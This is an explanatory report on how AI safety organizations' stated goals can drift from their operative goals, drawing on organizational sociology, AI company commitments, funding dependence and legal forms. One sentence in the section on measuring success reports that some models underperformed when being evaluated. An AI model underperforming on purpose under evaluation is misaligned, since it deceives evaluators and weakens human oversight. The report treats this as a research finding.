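# Stated and Operative Goals in AI Safety Organizations: Detecting and Preventing a Gap

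## What it means for stated and operative goals to come apart

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, companies and public bodies whose declared purpose is to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including catastrophic harm. Outsiders know most of them through the organizations' own accounts of what they do, and those accounts can be wrong. An organization may have gradually moved away from its purpose, a funder or company may have gained influence over it, or its founders may have set it up to serve a hidden aim. Sociologists studied gaps between stated and operative goals in hospitals, schools and charities long before AI safety organizations existed, and most of the vocabulary for judging a case comes from their work.

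### An invented case

Suppose a nonprofit called the Tarn Institute opens in 2021. Its charter commits it to studying catastrophic risk from AI and publishing what it finds. For two years, eight researchers do that on foundation grants. In 2023, an AI company pays the institute to test a chatbot before release. The work goes well and more contracts follow. By 2026, the website still describes an institute that studies catastrophic risk, but twenty-four of the institute's thirty staff test that one company's products. The company supplies 70 percent of the institute's income and lends it the computing power that the other six researchers need.

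Tarn's *stated goals* are the aims it declares in its charter, filings, mission statement and public promises. Its *operative goals* are the aims its decisions, spending and staffing actually serve, which by 2026 are mostly quality control for one firm. *Decoupling* is a lasting gap between what an organization formally declares and what it does or achieves. One contract taken to cover the rent would not count as decoupling, but Tarn's three years of hiring for contract work does.

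Tarn is also an example of *resource dependence*, in which an organization relies on an outside party for money, access, staff or computing power, giving that party influence over it. An outsider could see part of this in the institute's *Form 990*, the public return that US tax-exempt organizations file each year, which shows their mission, spending, officers and pay. The return would show that contract income had overtaken grants, but probably not which company paid.

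### Official goals and operative goals

The American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished official from operative goals in 1961, using general hospitals as his main example. Official goals are the general purposes found in "the charter, annual reports, public statements" (Perrow, quoted on the website Quotewise). Perrow thought them "purposely vague and general" (quoted in Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014, *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*). They leave out the choice among different ways of reaching a goal, the ranking of competing goals, and the unofficial goals that groups inside the organization pursue. Operative goals are the ends that an organization seeks through its actual operating policies (Perrow, paraphrased in Oelberger, 2018, *Cui Bono?*).

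Kerr (1975) gave a political example. Almost nobody objects to the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care. People start to object when the goal becomes operative, that is, when someone specifies where the money will come from and which other goals must give way. AI ethics principles are similarly easy to agree with. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, note that principles from different institutions and countries converge surprisingly closely on fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency. Organizations struggle to put those principles into practice, often because the principles are abstract and nobody has tied them to specific practices.

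Charities commonly have official goals that are "multiple, vague, and conflicting", according to Oelberger, so a vague mission is poor evidence of bad faith. But vague goals, combined with light outside oversight, let whoever controls the organization redirect it. Someone could argue that "Reduce catastrophic risk from AI" covers mathematical research, lobbying, or Tarn's product tests. A promise to publish every finding is much easier to check against what the organization does.

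### Structure adopted for legitimacy

An organization can maintain departments, policies and procedures that do little to steer its work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, attributed this to outside expectations. The law, public opinion and the professions establish which structures a proper school, hospital or firm should have. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, and improves its chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work. When the structures conflict with the work, the organization keeps them in place but does not let them direct what it does.

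The gap between stated and operative goals is widest where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, but the output of schools, government bureaus and research units is much harder to grade, so people judge these organizations by whether they have the right parts and follow the right procedures. Meyer and Rowan write that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," and that such organizations tend to avoid collecting data on results because inspection threatens the confidence they depend on.

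Safety evaluation in AI shows some of the same pattern. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. A laboratory that published none would look negligent, so it has a reason to publish regardless of what the tests might find. The tests can still be useful, but their existence is weak evidence of the laboratory's aims. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) extends Meyer and Rowan's argument with the hypothesis that layers of compliance, legal, ethics and audit staff can weaken control over AI, because each added layer disperses authority.

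### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In *policy-practice decoupling*, an organization does not carry out its declared policy, or does so only for show. In *means-ends decoupling*, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not serve the goal for which it was adopted. If Tarn promises to publish all its test results and withholds half of them, that is policy-practice decoupling. If it publishes every result but tests only for rude or inaccurate answers, that is means-ends decoupling, because Tarn has kept its promise but the tests have little to do with catastrophe.

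The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are an example of policy without practice. Twenty AI companies promised, among other things, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported in November 2025 that eight of them had not done so. This failure is easy to verify because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

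Other promises are harder to score. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent. On protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. But the grades are based on what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights well and never describes how would also have scored zero. A low grade on that item may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure instead of a broken promise.

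The clearest AI example of means-ends decoupling concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure models. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores rise with general ability. A team could work honestly for years to raise such a score and mostly be measuring how much more capable models had become. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They conclude from the accidents involving the *Challenger* shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX that an organization can complete its safety processes in full and still produce a catastrophe. They apply this to AI by analogy, since there is no comparable AI disaster to study.

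Both kinds of gap occur in ordinary charities. For *Decoupling revisited* (2012), Bromley, Hwang and Powell interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic plans, which set out an organization's goals and how it will reach them. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. Some plans were never carried out, which the paper attributes to a lack of will or capacity. Other organizations planned routinely, but it was hard to see how the planning contributed to their mission. About half the sample had yearly budgets under $200,000, and organizations that small may fail to do what they promised only because nobody has the time.

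Closing the gap between rules and practice can open a gap between practice and the rules' purpose. Wijen (2014) argues this in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, drawing on labels for sustainable timber, fish and coffee. To stop firms from complying only for show, standard-setters write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives. But rigid rules fit varied local conditions badly, so firms that follow them exactly may do little for forests or workers. Similarly, a donor who demands that Tarn complete forty tests a year will probably get forty tests, but those tests may do little for the goal they were meant to serve.

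### When success means that nothing happens

Wijen calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what organizations do, connecting it to outcomes, and measuring the results. Work on catastrophic risk has all three problems, and its results are very hard to measure because there is no event to count when the work succeeds.

A decade without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that a safety organization's work is effective. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and effective work would halve it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95 percent if the work is effective and about 90 percent if it achieves nothing. Such a decade is only about 1.05 times as likely if the work is effective, so it should barely change a donor's opinion of an organization that cites it as proof of success. These figures are made up, but any small risk gives a similar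 result.

Organizations therefore report on things that are easier to measure, such as papers published and models tested. Sources disagree about how well a test can serve as a proxy for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. Testers cannot foresee every failure, and in experiments some models have underperformed when being evaluated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues against the view that evaluations are nearly worthless. Given a harm rate, a sample size and a standard of proof, one can compute which claims a test supports. By ordinary statistics, 300 independent trials without a harmful answer support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are harmful under those test conditions. Supporting a rate below one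 in a million would take about three million trials without a harmful answer.

The second position seems more useful for judging an organization because it shifts attention from whether Tarn tests models to whether Tarn claims more than its tests support. It does not help much with the largest risks, where nobody can run the trial.

### Four explanations for a gap

The facts about Tarn in 2026 fit at least four histories.

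In the first case, the board votes in 2024 to make product testing the institute's main work. It rewrites the mission statement, tells its donors why, and offers to return grants they gave for research. This is *honest revision*, a change of goals that leaders decide on, announce and explain to those who relied on the old ones. Tarn's unchanged website is evidence against honest revision. The UK AI Safety Institute came closer to it when it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts of its mandate in 15 months, away from broad AI safety and toward national security. People who preferred the broader mandate had grounds to object, but they could see the change in the name.

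*Mission drift* is gradual movement away from the stated goals without anyone deciding to abandon them. Each contract paid salaries and taught the staff something, and nobody at any meeting discussed what the institute was for. The pressures that cause drift are well documented. Vague goals make it easier because staff can build programs they believe in without contradicting the stated goals.

*Capture* means that an organization comes to serve the interests of a funder, company or other party on which it depends. The company need not give orders. Tarn's director may drop a critical paper because the contract comes up for renewal in the spring, and may sincerely describe the decision as a matter of priorities. Unlike drift, which can take an institute in any direction, capture leads it to make the choices that suit the company, including some that leave the institute worse off.

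The last history is *concealment*, in which leaders know that the operative goals differ from the stated ones and hide the difference. Tarn would be a case of concealment if its director knew that the institute now exists to give one company favorable test results, and kept the old mission on the website so that donors and reporters would go on trusting it.

A *front group* is an organized form of concealment. It presents itself as independent but does not plainly disclose the sponsor that created, funds or directs it. Tarn would be one if the company's lawyers had set it up in 2021 and paid its first grants through an intermediary. Many of its researchers might not know this. Concealment can also occur without a sponsor, as when a founder hides a private aim. A sponsor's money does not make an organization a front if the organization plainly discloses it. Distinguishing a front from an ordinary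 dependent nonprofit requires separate tests.

An organization can go through more than one of these histories in turn. An institute may drift into dependence, serve the company for some years and start hiding this only when a journalist calls. The beneficiaries can also be insiders. Oelberger, who studied 25 grantmaking foundations, looks at charities that serve their own members' private interests, and gives the example of a human rights organization that holds its staff conference at a five-star beach resort in the Bahamas.

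A gap between stated and operative goals does not by itself show how it arose. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the firm, some gaps were intentional and others emerged without intent. In AI, Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed about 300 more people in such roles, and found that uncertainty and the assumption that someone else was responsible held back ethical action. Meyer and Rowan went further and called the good faith that keeps a decoupled organization running "in no way fraudulent".

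A gap between stated and operative goals can do harm even when nobody meant to deceive, and a donor may reasonably stop funding Tarn without deciding whether anybody lied. Accusing Tarn's leaders of deceit, however, requires evidence of what they knew and what they told people.

### Kinds of organization and their legal forms

Research nonprofits study how AI systems fail and how to make them safer. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant. Grantmakers, such as Redwood's funder Coefficient Giving, pass donors' money to other organizations and so shape the aims of a whole field. Evaluators test models, sometimes under contract to the companies that built them and sometimes for a government, as the UK institute does. Advocacy groups press for laws or try to change public opinion.

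Both sides of the argument over AI regulation have political committees that spend money on elections. Leading the Future, which opposes much of that regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a committee that favors regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). All of these donors have a stake in the outcome, but their names are public, so their funding alone does not make either committee a front.

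The last kind of organization is a company with a declared safety mission, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It builds the technology whose dangers it promises to limit, and its investors expect a return.

These organizations take one of a few legal forms under US law, two of which are named after paragraphs of the tax code. An organization's form determines what it may do and how much outsiders can learn about its finances.

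| Legal form | What it may do | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Research, education and limited lobbying. It may not support or oppose candidates. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. | Form 990 is public. A private foundation must reveal its donors, but other charities need not. |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare organization | Unlimited lobbying for its cause, and some election spending if politics is not its primary activity. Donors get no deduction. | Form 990 is public, but the organization can generally keep donors' names private. |
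| Super PAC | Raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give money to candidates or plan its advertising with them. | It reports donors to the Federal Election Commission. A donor may itself be a group that keeps its own donors private. |
| Public benefit corporation | Trade for profit. Its charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against profit. | It files no Form 990. In Delaware it owes its shareholders a report on the purpose every two years and need not publish it. |

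Groups that spend on elections without disclosing the source of their money are called "dark money" groups. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Donor secrecy is often legal, and some donors have innocent reasons to want it, but it removes the evidence that would show a group is not a front.

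The same people may run a charity, a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC under similar names, and a nonprofit may control a company, as OpenAI's foundation does. A promise binds only the organization that made it, so judging whether a promise was kept has to start with identifying which organization made it.

### The order of the judgment

The steps below start with public information and end with what only insiders may know, because someone who starts with motive tends to interpret every later fact in light of it.

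1. Record the promises, with their dates and the legal body that made them. Without a dated record, an edited mission statement looks as though it had always been there.
2. Compare them with conduct: spending, staffing and decisions, above all decisions in which keeping the promise cost something.
3. Trace the money, along with access and computing power, back to whoever supplies it.
4. Test independence. Find out whether the organization could publish a result that its largest supporter disliked, and whether it ever has.
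5. Test for a front group, which means looking for a sponsor whose role the organization does not plainly disclose.
6. Decide which of the four explanations fits the evidence best, and how confidently.
7. Choose safeguards to match. A drifting board may need only a yearly review of its mission, while a captured evaluator needs another source of income.

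## How an organization moves away from its mission

An organization can move away from its mission through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible at the time. Sociologists and management researchers have identified several causes: a wish to look respectable, a means that becomes an end, pressure from a funder, imitation of other organizations, and changes in staff. Most cases involve more than one. Each cause leaves different traces in budgets, board minutes and hiring, so a donor or board member who knows the causes has a better idea of where to look.

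### Adopting a policy for legitimacy

In Meyer and Rowan's argument about legitimacy, outsiders press for a reform. Leaders see that they would lose support by refusing and lose money or control by carrying it out, so they adopt it on paper. The pressure eases, and few people check what happens next. For two decades, the evidence came mainly from case studies, which could show that this happened but not which organizations were most prone to it.

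Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, looked for the pattern in share buybacks. In a buyback program, a board approves a written plan for the company to buy a certain number of its own shares. The purchases return cash to shareholders that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks, and investors in the late 1980s were pressing for signs of such discipline. Share prices usually rose when a company announced a plan. But the plans set no deadlines, and a company could buy only a fraction of the shares or none.

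The study covered 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. For each year, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares a company bought back by the number available for repurchase under its plan. They also measured the chief executive's power over the board with an index of four factors: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to leave their plans unexecuted, as were companies whose leaders had already seen that this could be done, either from their own company's past or through directors who also sat on other boards.

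Buybacks go unfinished more often under powerful chief executives. A cash shortage or a rising share price can innocently explain an unfinished buyback, but these don't easily explain that pattern. The managers who had to carry out the buybacks stood to lose discretion over the cash, and the boards of these companies were poorly placed to make them follow through. An AI company that promises to delay any model it finds too dangerous, without saying who decides this or by what test, similarly makes it easier for its managers not to follow through.

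*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI products. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than developing AI systems. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff and often have to fit their evaluations into product teams' schedules, which leaves time only for a superficial check. In finance, hiring and health care, some organizations formally required fairness testing but seldom assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

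The review also describes how people complete required procedures they do not understand. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then picked some to try to justify the model. In several other studies, practitioners feared their own processes were turning into box-ticking. Some studies describe evaluations as performative or as "ethics washing", meaning ethical work done for appearances.

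This is policy-practice decoupling, but much of it seems to come from a lack of time and training, and few of the people involved sound as if they are deceiving anyone. The review mostly reflects what practitioners say about their jobs, since 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only three reported watching and questioning practitioners as they worked. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a stake in the subject, although the findings do not make the industry look good. Researchers have most often studied fairness testing, explaining models' outputs and documentation, so the results bear only indirectly on catastrophic risk.

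### When the means become the end

The sociologist Robert Merton described *goal displacement* in a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. A large organization needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for doing so. Over time the staff come to value the rules for their own sake, and they apply a rule even when it defeats its purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew with Admiral Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the rules required.

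Robert Michels described a related process among leaders in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing largely on Germany's Social Democrats, who were committed to both democracy and radical change. A mass party needs full-time officials to run its offices, newspapers and finances. The officials gain skills and contacts that ordinary members lack, which makes them hard to replace, and they come to depend on the party for their income and standing. They grow cautious because a bold policy might destroy the organization that supports them. Eventually they work to preserve the party rather than to change society, which was its original purpose.

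Michels considered this general enough to call it an iron law of oligarchy, but it has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two organized parties competed for office and members regularly voted out incumbents. Members could talk and organize without going through the leadership. A small research nonprofit whose board chooses its own members has nothing comparable, unless its staff or donors can act together.

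Building powerful systems in order to study them is the most disputed case in AI safety of a means that may have become an end. Supporters argue that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to them, and that a company that builds such models can also influence how others behave. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 partly for these reasons. In 2022, Dario Amodei held that the company should build models close to the state of the art but should not race ahead of other developers or stir up excitement about giant models.

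Goal displacement could happen in a few steps. Frontier models are expensive, so the company needs investors and customers, who expect better products. Those products require more staff, more computing power and still more capable models. After some years, most of the organization works on staying at the frontier, and its staff measure success by the company's position there. Critics think this has partly happened at Anthropic. They point to its growth into a company valued at $380 billion in February 2026, and to a revision of its safety policy that month, which removed what many readers had taken for a promise to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic answers that a developer that holds back alone loses ground to less responsible ones.

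That answer could be right, and growth alone doesn't disprove it, because a company faithfully following the original strategy would also have needed to grow. But the same reasoning would justify staying at the frontier in almost any circumstances. The strategy remains a means of reducing risk only if someone in the company can say what evidence would show that it no longer does so, and has the authority to act on that evidence.

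Testing what is measurable can also displace a goal less noticeably. When a funder asks an evaluator to show progress, the evaluator can point to test scores, so it builds more tests that produce them and hires people who are good at building such tests. Their publications and promotions then depend on scores. The evaluator stops working on questions that yield no score, such as how a model might behave after years of deployment, although nobody has judged them unimportant. Deng and colleagues find a similar imbalance in industry, where the available tools mostly evaluate a model's outputs and give little help with earlier choices, such as what problem a system should solve or how workers label its training data. Some companies now count documentation toward employees' performance ratings, which gives people a reason to do tedious but useful work, but also to produce documents that nobody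 reads.

An organization can undergo this kind of displacement while doing exactly what it promised. Researchers who studied an international NGO in Sri Lanka found that its faithful use of its accounting system undermined its social mission. An auditor checking whether staff followed the system would have found nothing wrong. In Bromley and Powell's terms, this was a gap between means and ends, and a reviewer could find it only by asking how the system affected the NGO's work with the people it served.

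### Dependence on outside suppliers

Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), starts from the fact that no organization produces everything it needs, so its suppliers can make demands. A supplier's power depends on how badly the organization needs the resource, how freely the supplier can withhold it, and whether the organization could get it elsewhere. A small grant can therefore give a funder more power than a large one if it pays for something irreplaceable.

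At the invented Tarn Institute, the main client also lends the risk researchers their computing power. If the client left, Tarn might find other clients within a year but might never find another lender of computing power, so even the researchers whose salaries come from foundations have reason to worry about offending the client. An outsider who looked only at the source of each salary would miss this dependence.

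Outside funding also changes who has influence within an organization. In a 1974 study of the University of Illinois, Salancik and Pfeffer found that departments that brought in more outside grants and contracts had more power, and that powerful departments received a larger share of the university's own general budget. At Tarn, the contract team would probably gain more say over how the institute spends its unrestricted donations, even if the client never expressed a view.

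People who expect a funder to react badly may change their behavior in advance. Two researchers who published a critique of the methods used to study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) later wrote that they and their colleagues had disagreed about whether publishing it would cost them and their institutions funding. Readers cannot tell from the literature how many papers others in their position decided not to write.

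Selection can produce the same result without any organization changing its views. Suppose twenty nonprofits hold sincere and varied opinions, and donors give mostly to the ten whose opinions suit them. After a few years, those ten are large, the others are tiny or gone, and the field as a whole has moved toward its donors' views. Anyone who interviewed the survivors would find only people who believe what they say.

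Dependence can also keep an organization committed to its stated mission. A funder who cares about that mission may be the main reason a board does not pursue easier money. Pfeffer and Salancik also emphasized that organizations work to reduce their dependence, such as by finding additional suppliers. Whether dependence moves an organization toward or away from its mission depends on what the funder wants and what the organization would do without the money, and people in AI safety disagree about both.

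### The dispute over playing down extinction risk

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, supplied much of the early funding and staff for AI safety. In a long-running dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where its members debate, critics argue that organizations founded to reduce existential risk now play down that risk to reach a wider audience.

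Critics describe a two-stage plan. An organization first works on less alarming problems and speaks in conventional terms to gain talented staff, political contacts and a good reputation, then uses that influence when there is a real chance to reduce existential risk. One critic pointed to an introductory course whose most accessible reading on AI risk covered discrimination, copyright, privacy and faulty self-driving cars before it reached anything catastrophic. The critic also reported meeting people who had finished the course but seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction.

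Contributors suggested several ways the plan could fail. An organization might keep its aim but never reach the second stage, because it can always gain more influence and has no clear signal for when to use it. Its staff might change their minds in small steps, each making the next easier. Or they might keep seeking the respect of the people around them, as most people do. This motive helps the mission when their colleagues admire work on extinction risk, but helps less in a government office where people admire other things.

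Defenders of the broader approach reply that a niche movement's vocabulary puts off people whose help it needs, and that nobody has to explain the history of their ideas in every introduction. Many people also care about discrimination and privacy for their own sake, so covering them need not be a way to hide other aims. Even the course's critic thought most of the compromises so far were reasonable, but worried about where they might lead.

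The participants also disagreed about the role of money. One argued that nonprofit leaders worry constantly about the next hire or layoff, that people come to believe what suits their funders over time, and that boards choose leaders who fit the funding. Another doubted that a group would lose its funding for being 20 or 30 percent more explicit about the risks it cared about, and blamed a shared feeling among funders and grantees that plain talk was embarrassing. A third pointed out that the main funders care about existential risk themselves. In this participant's view, groups move away from their mission when they do not trust those funders to keep supporting them and look for other donors, who are often less interested in extinction. A staff member of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) wrote separately that its grantees often disagree with it and that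 several regularly criticize leading AI companies.

These are mostly the impressions of people who know the field well and have friends on both sides. *Update on cause area focus working group* adds a little evidence from a survey of eight people on whether 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, should be more explicit about its focus on existential risk and the long-term future. Five thought it should, two disagreed and one was neutral. The sample is too small to represent a movement, but most respondents evidently thought that the organization's public presentation understated its actual priorities.

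An organization that softens its public language can create either of two opposite gaps. If it still works mainly on extinction risk but talks about other harms, it misleads newcomers, though its original donors get the work they paid for. If the new language gradually changes the work, newcomers get what the website describes, but the original donors no longer get what they paid for. Spending and staffing can show which gap exists, but not whether anyone intended it.

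### Copying respected peers

When leaders do not know what works, they tend to copy organizations that seem successful. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives this as a main reason why organizations in the same field grow alike. Leaders can see another organization's departments, policies and job titles, but usually not why they work there, or whether they work at all. AI safety organizations are prone to this kind of copying because success in their field is so hard to observe that people have to judge organizations by reputation instead of results.

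As a practice spreads, more organizations may adopt it without intending to use it. One example is long-term incentive plans, which reserve shares for chief executives so that their pay depends on the company's performance over several years. Westphal and Zajac found that companies that adopted these plans early were more likely to be serious about using them, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. In 54 percent of cases, companies granted no shares under their plans. The gap between adoption and use was widest in companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance, which had the most to gain from appearing disciplined.

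The buyback study adds that companies can also learn decoupling from their peers. A director who has watched one board announce a plan and then ignore it knows that the announcement alone may be enough. AI safety is a small field in which the same people advise, fund and sit on the boards of many organizations. Those ties can spread good practice quickly, but by the same reasoning they can spread the knowledge that a published safety policy brings credit before anyone has carried it out.

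Copying another organization's guidelines can also fail when the organization copying them sincerely intends to follow them. Deng and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, whose organizations were struggling to apply the responsible-AI guidelines of large technology companies. The guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of developing an AI system. Startups have even more difficulty because they lack the dedicated teams that such guidelines often assume. A ten-person laboratory that adopts a large company's safety framework may not have the staff to carry out much of it.

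The order in which organizations adopt a policy is a useful but weak clue to how serious they are about it. An organization that wrote a policy before anybody expected one probably had its own reason for doing so. One that adopted the same policy after all its competitors may have been just as serious but slower, so a reviewer still has to find out whether anyone uses it.

### Replacing believers with professionals

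An organization's founders usually care about its mission, since little else would have attracted them. As the organization grows, it hires accountants, lobbyists, engineers and managers for their skills. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organization's character comes from who applies, whom it selects and who leaves. If new staff care less about the mission, they shift the culture slightly. The most committed members notice first, and they leave because they dislike the change. Their departure shifts the culture further and makes the organization less attractive to people like them.

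If employees who care mainly about catastrophic risk leave Tarn faster than their colleagues, they can become a minority even if recruiting doesn't change. Suppose Tarn stays the same size and half of the people it hires care mainly about catastrophic risk. If they leave at the same rate as their colleagues, they will eventually make up half the staff, whatever that rate is. If they leave twice as fast, they will eventually make up a third.

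Some evidence of such departures comes from industry. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners described coworkers who had avoided or given up responsible-AI work for better-resourced projects because it lacked time, staff and support. Some of those who stayed described burnout. The coworkers moved away from a neglected task, often within the same company, so the parallel with founders leaving a nonprofit is loose.

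Professional staff change how a nonprofit operates. In *The Rationalization of Charity* (2009), Hwang and Powell found that organizations run by full-time paid managers were more likely to have plans, independent audits and numerical evaluations of their programs. They used the same sample of 200 Bay Area nonprofits as the research on strategic plans. These practices don't show that the organizations cared less about their missions. A founder who keeps no accounts and evaluates nothing can fail the people a charity serves despite believing completely in the cause.

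Professional hiring also accounted for much of the improvement that Deng and colleagues report. In the earlier studies, responsible-AI work often depended on individual advocates who found problems by chance and raised them informally. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts with established procedures. Some forum critics think that AI safety has diluted its purpose by recruiting outsiders. Others think it too insular, and note that the people who run its grantmaking teams have learned that work almost entirely inside effective altruism. Both complaints can be valid for different parts of an organization. An evaluator might do well to hire outsiders to run its finances while making sure that some of the people who choose its research agenda would leave if the mission changed.

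### When talk runs ahead of action

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a gap between what a company says about social responsibility and what it does can be useful. When a company announces an ideal it does not yet meet, employees and critics can quote the announcement to its managers, who find it embarrassing to do nothing, and the company's practice moves closer to the ideal. Outsiders who punish every gap may lead organizations to promise less, and a company that declares only what it already does has no public ideal to work toward.

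Staff turnover, which can wear down a mission, can also put a neglected policy into effect. András Tilcsik observed this from the inside at a government agency in a post-communist country and described it in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010). The agency had adopted a new budgeting policy under outside pressure. Its leaders, whose outlook came from the old system, did not believe in the policy and went on allocating money informally. To appear to follow it, the agency brought in younger staff trained to run the official procedure. These newcomers believed in the policy, and as their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to allocate its budget by the official procedure.

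The history of responsible AI gives the argument some support. Studies from before 2023 often found a gap between companies' published principles and the daily work of their technical teams, and many practitioners had done no fairness testing. Later studies describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and testing that some developers call habitual. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important. The published principles may have contributed, but so may European privacy law, better software and customer demand. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often cite the risk of regulation to win their managers' support, which suggests that stated principles had the most effect where somebody could enforce them.

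The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), which used ten years of data from more than 400 corporations to examine what happened after companies adopted incentive plans for their chief executives. Share prices rose even when the company did not carry out the plan. Adopting a plan for show also made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. The promise replaced the improvement because investors had already approved and had little reason to keep pressing.

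The agency and the corporations differed in who held power after the announcement. The agency had given the policy to people who believed in it and could rise to positions of power. In the corporations, decoupling was most common where the person who stood to lose from the policy dominated the board responsible for enforcing it. An AI safety organization that announces more than it can yet do deserves more patience if it has also given the promise a budget and a staff member with the authority to insist on it. Tilcsik's agency took years to implement its policy, but a developer that releases a more capable model every few months may face the situation its promise was meant for before anyone has put the promise into practice.

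## Recording what the organization has promised

The first step is to record what the organization has promised. Each entry needs the promise's exact words, its date, the legal entity that made it, and a saved copy of the document. A reviewer who looks at spending or staffing first may overlook promises that the organization kept.

### Which documents bind most

A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, also called its articles, usually binds it more tightly than anything else it writes. The organization must use its property for the purposes in the certificate, and a state attorney general can sue to enforce them. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes its December 2015 certificate, which gives its purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. OpenAI also promised to "seek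 to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and irrevocably dedicated its property to these purposes, but the purpose clause does not mention safety.

Bylaws set out who may make decisions, including who may change the certificate. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed with the same form, the directors were the corporation's only members, and the members voted on amendments to both documents. The directors could therefore rewrite the purpose they had to follow, which is common in nonprofits, and at some point they did. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by opponents of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the purpose in the articles as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A reviewer holding OpenAI to its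 certificate must find out which version was in force at the time.

The next record is the tax return, Form 990, which an officer signs under penalties of perjury. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use the mission statement on the form to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption. But an organization can reword that statement every year without asking anyone. Although it must report significant changes to its governing documents on the form, a new mission statement need not involve such a change. In its return for 2018, OpenAI dropped a sentence about openness from its mission and reported no significant changes to its governing documents.

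A nonprofit's original application for tax exemption is also worth reading because it records what the founders told the government. OpenAI indicated in its application that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI announced a for-profit partnership in 2019. One person ABC News interviewed saw nothing wrong with this, since the plan may have developed later. That seems fair, because an organization can state its current plans without promising to keep them.

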